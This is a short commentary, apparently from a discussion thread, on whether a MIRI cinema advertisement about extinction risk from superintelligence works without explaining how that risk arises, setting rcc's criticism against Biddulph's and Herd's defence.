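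As rcc explains, an emotional appeal normally makes people feel bad about something and then asks them to help stop it. This advertisement makes viewers feel bad about human extinction, which hardly anyone favours, and then asks them to stop superintelligence. Viewers who don't already know how superintelligence could lead to extinction have no reason to do what it asks. rcc asks readers whether they would visit a website for more information if an advertisement told them that scientists were trying to kill them.

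rcc's complaint is more basic than the usual one. Someone who asks "how exactly?" normally understands that a superintelligence is supposed to be dangerous and wants to know how it would physically kill people. rcc thought viewers wouldn't understand even that much. MIRI has explained the connection at length in *The Problem* and in its leaders' book, but it left that explanation out of the video.

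Caleb Biddulph and Seth Herd defended the campaign. Biddulph argued that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that an AI might kill everyone. He thought the movement had plenty of intellectual arguments for people who enjoy them, and that many others respond better to emotion first and explanation later. Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because a cause that never advertises seems to have few supporters. He also thought the basic idea was intuitive: companies are building something smarter than people, and it doesn't always do what they want.

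rcc agreed that emotion was a good place to start, but not that films had done the explaining. Most people's idea of AI comes from bad help-desk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, rcc replied, so the Terminator seems to them to have very little to do with it.

Coxon left much the same explanation out of his post, which still reached a vast audience. But he had just quit his job, and an alarmed colleague backed him up within hours. A cinema advertisement comes from an organisation most of the audience has never heard of, and viewers know somebody paid for it. If people judge an unexplained warning mainly by who is giving it, MIRI probably needs the explanation more than Coxon did.
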